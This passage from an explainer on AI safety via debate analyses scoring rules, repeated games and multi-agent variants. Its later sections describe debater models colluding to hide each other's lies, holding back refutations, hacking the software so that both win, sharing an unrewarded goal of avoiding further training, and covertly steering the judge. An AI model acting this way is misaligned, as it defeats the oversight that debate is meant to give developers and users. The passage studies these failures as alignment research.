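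With these numbers, Bob would still mention the flaw if his initial chance of winning were below 45%, so the rule mostly silences debaters who are already doing well. If an inconclusive debate also reduced each debater's payoff by 1, Bob would never gain by mentioning this flaw, however far behind he was, so this harsher rule would silence everyone.

A developer can avoid acting on inconclusive debates without this side effect, by discarding the answer but still scoring the debate as a draw.

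Shared rewards cause similar trouble. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but they had no prior definition of honesty to apply, so the debaters could earn the reward by telling lies that were consistent with each other. Sharing a reward makes more sense when the developer can measure the goal directly. In *The Alignment Waltz* (2025), for example, both agents aim to answer safely without refusing harmless requests. Chen and colleagues also gave their collaborative debaters a common goal.

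### Paying debaters to concede

Demski had a similar picture of debate to Kovařík's but reached the opposite conclusion about payoffs. If the judge gives a single verdict at the end, a debater who is losing has nothing to lose by lying, and might get the last word. Demski therefore proposed scoring every turn:

- A debater gets 1 point for an apparently decisive refutation of what its opponent has just said.
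- The opponent loses 2 points.
- A debater who concedes or says something unconvincing gets nothing for that turn.

The points add up over the debate, which has some chance of ending after each turn.

The larger penalty is meant to make lying lose points on average. Suppose a lie always convinces the judge at first, the opponent can always refute it, and the debate has a 10% chance of ending before the opponent replies. If the debater lost only 1 point when refuted, which would make the game zero-sum, a lie would earn 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 points on average. With a penalty of 2 points, it earns 1 − (0.9 × 2) = −0.8, so the debater does better by conceding.

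However, each refutation now lowers the debaters' combined score by one point. In Demski's example, one debater suggests that the user spend $100 on a kitten. The other objects that the user may have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten, and the second concedes. Each debater has gained 1 point and lost 2, so both would have been better off if the second had not objected.

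Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments that these payoffs don't solve the problem. If some honest arguments have no convincing refutation, an honest debater can use them to win an ordinary zero-sum debate, even if a dishonest opponent keeps talking. If every argument has a convincing refutation, nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones, so no scoring rule can make honesty the only equilibrium.

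Shah added that the new payoffs could protect liars. If Alice opens with a lie, Bob gains 1 point for exposing it but then loses 2 if she finds a convincing false reply. He should therefore keep quiet if he thinks she has more than a 50% chance of finding one.

Demski then added a note to the post, admitting that it didn't "provide much of an argument for preferring non-zero-sum scoring". Demski still thought that every argument might have a convincing refutation, but that false refutations might be harder to find during training than honest ones. Training could then lead to honesty even if the game also had dishonest equilibria. However, if false refutations are hard to find, a liar will also struggle to keep going under zero-sum rules, so this is only a weak reason for the extra penalty. Demski agreed that the penalty would help only in rather strange situations.

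Demski also suggested that developers could punish lies in this game if they learned to detect them by inspecting a neural network, because neither debater needs to lie. Neither debater needs to lie in the 2018 game either, since both may give the same answer.

### Debaters who also value the truth

Payoffs can also depart from zero-sum when the debaters themselves want to find the truth. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) modelled debates without a judge, between debaters who want true beliefs but dislike changing their minds. Each debater starts with a random opinion on, say, three yes-or-no propositions, which gives eight possible positions, one of them true.

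An argument rules out some positions. For example, "p, therefore q" rules out every position in which p is true and q is false. If this includes a debater's own position, it moves to the nearest one that remains. At the end, its payoff is

w × v − d

where v is the number of its beliefs that are true, d is the number of times it changed its mind about a proposition, and w is the weight it gives to truth. If w is 4.5, a debater will change its mind up to four times to gain one more true belief.

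The debaters can refuse to debate or follow one of 16 strategies, which differ in whose beliefs the debater uses as premises and conclusions. A bold debater might argue from premises it believes to a conclusion it rejects, which refutes its own position. A compromising debater might argue from its own beliefs to something its opponent believes, so it has to change its mind only if they disagree about the conclusion.

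Handfield and colleagues calculated the equilibria for several weights, with an 80% chance that the debate continues after each argument:

- When w is 2.5, both debaters would do best by compromising. But in every equilibrium without randomisation, at least one refuses to debate.
- When w is 4.5, there is an equilibrium in which one debater is bold and the other compromises, leaving most of the mind-changing to its opponent.
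- When w is 9.5, there is an equilibrium in which both are bold, which is also the best outcome for both.

In all these cases, it is also an equilibrium for both to refuse. Their beliefs are then right half the time on average.

If debaters care a lot about truth and the debate is likely to be short, the only equilibrium left after removing inferior strategies is for both to be bold. In longer debates, one debater can leave the bold arguing to the other. If the debaters sometimes accept invalid arguments, they can rule out the truth by mistake, and refusing to debate becomes the best choice over a much wider range of weights.

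Debaters who care more about truth can end up with less accurate beliefs. This happens in a narrow range where they choose their strategies at random. A player who mixes strategies must be indifferent between them, so when one debater cares more about truth, the other must obstruct the truth more often to keep the first indifferent.

AI debaters trained to win aren't usually penalized for changing their minds, so we can learn little about them from these equilibria. But the model is a counterexample to the idea that adding some concern for truth to the payoffs can only help.

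### When the same debaters meet again

Two models trained on millions of debates could conceivably go easy on each other now in return for favours later. Irving and colleagues argued that repetition does not change optimal play in a zero-sum game. If each debate is zero-sum, so is the series. A debater can guarantee its maximin value in every debate by treating each one separately, and no deal can give both debaters more than that.

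To see why this depends on the payoffs, suppose both debaters make a flawed argument in every debate. Each decides, without knowing the other's choice, whether to refute the other's argument or keep quiet. The table compares Demski's payoffs with a zero-sum version in which the opponent loses only 1 point when refuted.

| | Zero-sum payoffs | Demski's payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both refute | 0 each | −1 each |
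| Only Alice refutes | Alice 1, Bob −1 | Alice 1, Bob −2 |
| Both keep quiet | 0 each | 0 each |

In a single debate, refuting is the dominant strategy under either set of payoffs. But Demski's payoffs create a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players would be better off if neither followed its dominant strategy. In a long series of debates, the debaters can keep a truce in which neither refutes the other, and if one of them breaks it, both refute in every later debate. A debater who breaks the truce gains 1 point in that debate and loses 1 point in each later one. The truce is an equilibrium if every debate has at least a 50% chance of being followed by another.

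With zero-sum payoffs, breaking the truce also gains a debater 1 point, but the debaters lose nothing when they go back to refuting each other. Neither can punish the other for breaking the truce, so it can't last.

The 2018 argument requires the debaters' aims to be opposed over the whole series of debates, and a developer could easily violate this by accident. For instance, if a model got more reward for staying in use and the developer retired any pair of models caught lying, each debater would want to hide the other's lies as well as its own. The debaters might also share a goal that the developer never rewarded, such as avoiding further training. Irving and colleagues discussed an extreme case in which one debater, Alice, hacks the software so that both debaters win forever. The other, Bob, could win the current debate by reporting her, but he would have no reason to because the hack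 already lets him win.

Even debaters with exactly opposite goals can cooperate if they have different beliefs. If Alice thinks confusing the judge will help her and Bob thinks it will help him, both will want to do it. This is less likely when the debaters are copies of one model with the same information.

Cooperation also requires the debaters to look beyond the current debate. Demski thought that people who worry about collusion treat the training process too much like a person. If training rewards a model for one turn or one debate at a time, it learns to refute its opponent in a prisoner's dilemma. The exception is a model that has developed longer-term goals of its own, which would be the hardest case to notice.

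Zero-sum payoffs at least make it possible in principle to detect when Bob keeps quiet about a flaw, because he gives up reward that another critic could earn. Buhl and colleagues suggest having a trusted model write many arguments and using the best of them to estimate how much a debater could gain by exploring further. If the trusted model regularly does better than a more capable Bob, Bob may be holding back. The test can't find flaws that only Bob can see, and Buhl and colleagues say they don't yet know how to get robust guarantees.

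### Aims that don't affect the verdict

Debaters can also pursue another goal without losing any debates. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) add a second term to the payoff for winning. This term rewards some hidden aim, such as telling the judge something unrelated to the question. If several arguments are equally likely to win, even a tiny weight on the hidden aim determines which one the debater uses.

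They studied this in the version of doubly-efficient debate for noisy human answers, where Alice states a probability at every step. The rules tolerate small errors, so she can move each probability slightly up or down. Bob has no reason to object, because the judge would find her estimate close enough and he would lose. Each step reveals very little, but the total revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

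Holland and colleagues propose checking whether Alice's errors persist in one direction over several rounds. This limits how much she can reveal but gives the judge more work. Their result doesn't contradict the doubly-efficient debate theorem, which guarantees only a correct verdict, but it means that a debate with the right winner can still influence the judge in ways nobody intended.

### Adding more debaters

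With three or more players, zero-sum payoffs no longer guarantee that the players' interests are opposed, since two of them can gain while the third loses. Finding an equilibrium also becomes harder. A computer can find one in polynomial time for a two-player zero-sum game written out as a table. For three or more players, the problem belongs to a class called PPAD, for which nobody knew a polynomial-time method when Irving and colleagues wrote.

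Irving and colleagues suggested using a new pair of debaters at each step, with the judge choosing a winner from each pair. This keeps each contest zero-sum and gives debaters no reason to defend a lie that someone else told at an earlier step. But the judge has to pick each winner partway through the debate, which may be much harder than judging the whole.

Sornwanee found that the number of debaters can determine whether they tell the truth. The model extends the earlier example with two debaters to n agents, who choose in turn between two answers. If they disagree, every agent presents evidence for its answer in each of many rounds. Each piece of evidence adds 1 to the score of the false answer or 1 + λ to that of the true one, where λ is small. The user picks the answer with the higher score and then chooses one of its supporters at random as the winner. Each agent gets 1 for winning,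 plus a small amount ε if the user is right.

Suppose λ is positive, so the evidence slightly favours the truth, and ε is negative, so the agents slightly prefer the user to be wrong.

With two agents, as in the earlier example, the stronger evidence for the truth decides any disagreement, so both tell the truth despite this preference.

With three agents, two always outvote one, because λ is too small to make up the difference. The third agent's payoffs are:

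| First two answers | Third agent tells the truth | Third agent lies | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | ⅓ + ε | ε | Truth |
| One true, one false | ½ + ε | ½ | Lie |
| Both false | 0 | ⅓ | Lie |

If the first agent has told the truth, the second gets ⅓ + ε by agreeing but ½ by lying, because the third will join it in the lie. If the first agent has lied, the second gets ⅓ by lying too and 0 by telling the truth, because the third will lie. So the second agent always lies. The first agent would be outvoted if it told the truth, so all three lie.

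The same pattern holds for larger numbers of agents. An even number can tie, and λ breaks the tie. With an odd number, the last agent may have to choose between two equally large winning groups, and ε determines which one it joins.

| | Evidence slightly favours the truth | Evidence slightly favours the falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents slightly prefer the user to be right** | All tell the truth | Truth if n is odd, lies if n is even |
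| **Agents slightly prefer the user to be wrong** | Truth if n is even, lies if n is odd | All lie |

Sornwanee proved the two cases that depend on n, and the other two follow by the same steps.

In Sornwanee's model, using an odd number of debaters to avoid ties therefore makes the decision depend on the agents' preferences instead of the evidence. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026) used groups of three, five and seven language models to avoid tied majority votes. But its experiment doesn't test the theorem, because the agents were trying to agree on an answer and weren't competing to be chosen.

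### How much depends on the ties

Sornwanee's theorem is correct under its assumptions, but small changes to them can reverse the result. In the case with three agents, the outcome depends on what the third would do if the first two disagreed. If the third slightly preferred the user to be right, while the other two preferred the user to be wrong, the third would side with the truth after a split. The second agent would then tell the truth whatever the first had said, and the first would tell the truth too. A developer would therefore need to know whether the last agent to speak prefers the user to be right or wrong, even if that preference is very small.

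The result for two agents depends on how they share the reward. An agent that contradicts a lie wins outright, while one that joins the lie has only an even chance of winning. If every supporter of the winning answer received the full reward, the second agent would get 1 by joining the lie and 1 + ε by contradicting it. Since ε is negative, both agents would lie.

The theorem also requires |λ| < 1/n and |ε| < 1/n². With three agents, one honest agent can outweigh two liars only if the evidence for the truth is more than twice as strong as the evidence for the falsehood. But with 101 agents, an advantage of just over 2% lets 50 honest agents beat 51 liars. All 101 then tell the truth, even though the number of agents is odd. The difference between odd and even groups is therefore hard to sustain when the groups are large, unless the evidence is almost perfectly balanced.

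When the evidence is that balanced, an even split takes a long time to resolve. If the user initially gives the false answer a 90% probability and λ is 0.01, two agents who disagree have to present evidence for at least 220 rounds before the true answer wins. In a shorter debate, the user's prior opinion determines the outcome, and both agents would go along with it. With two agents against one, the majority needs only three rounds to overcome the same prior.

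Finally, the agents have to answer in turn. If three agents answer at the same time, it is an equilibrium for all of them to tell the truth and also for all of them to lie, because anyone who disagrees with the other two loses. Two agents can't settle on a lie if the evidence slightly favours the truth, because either one can defeat the lie alone.
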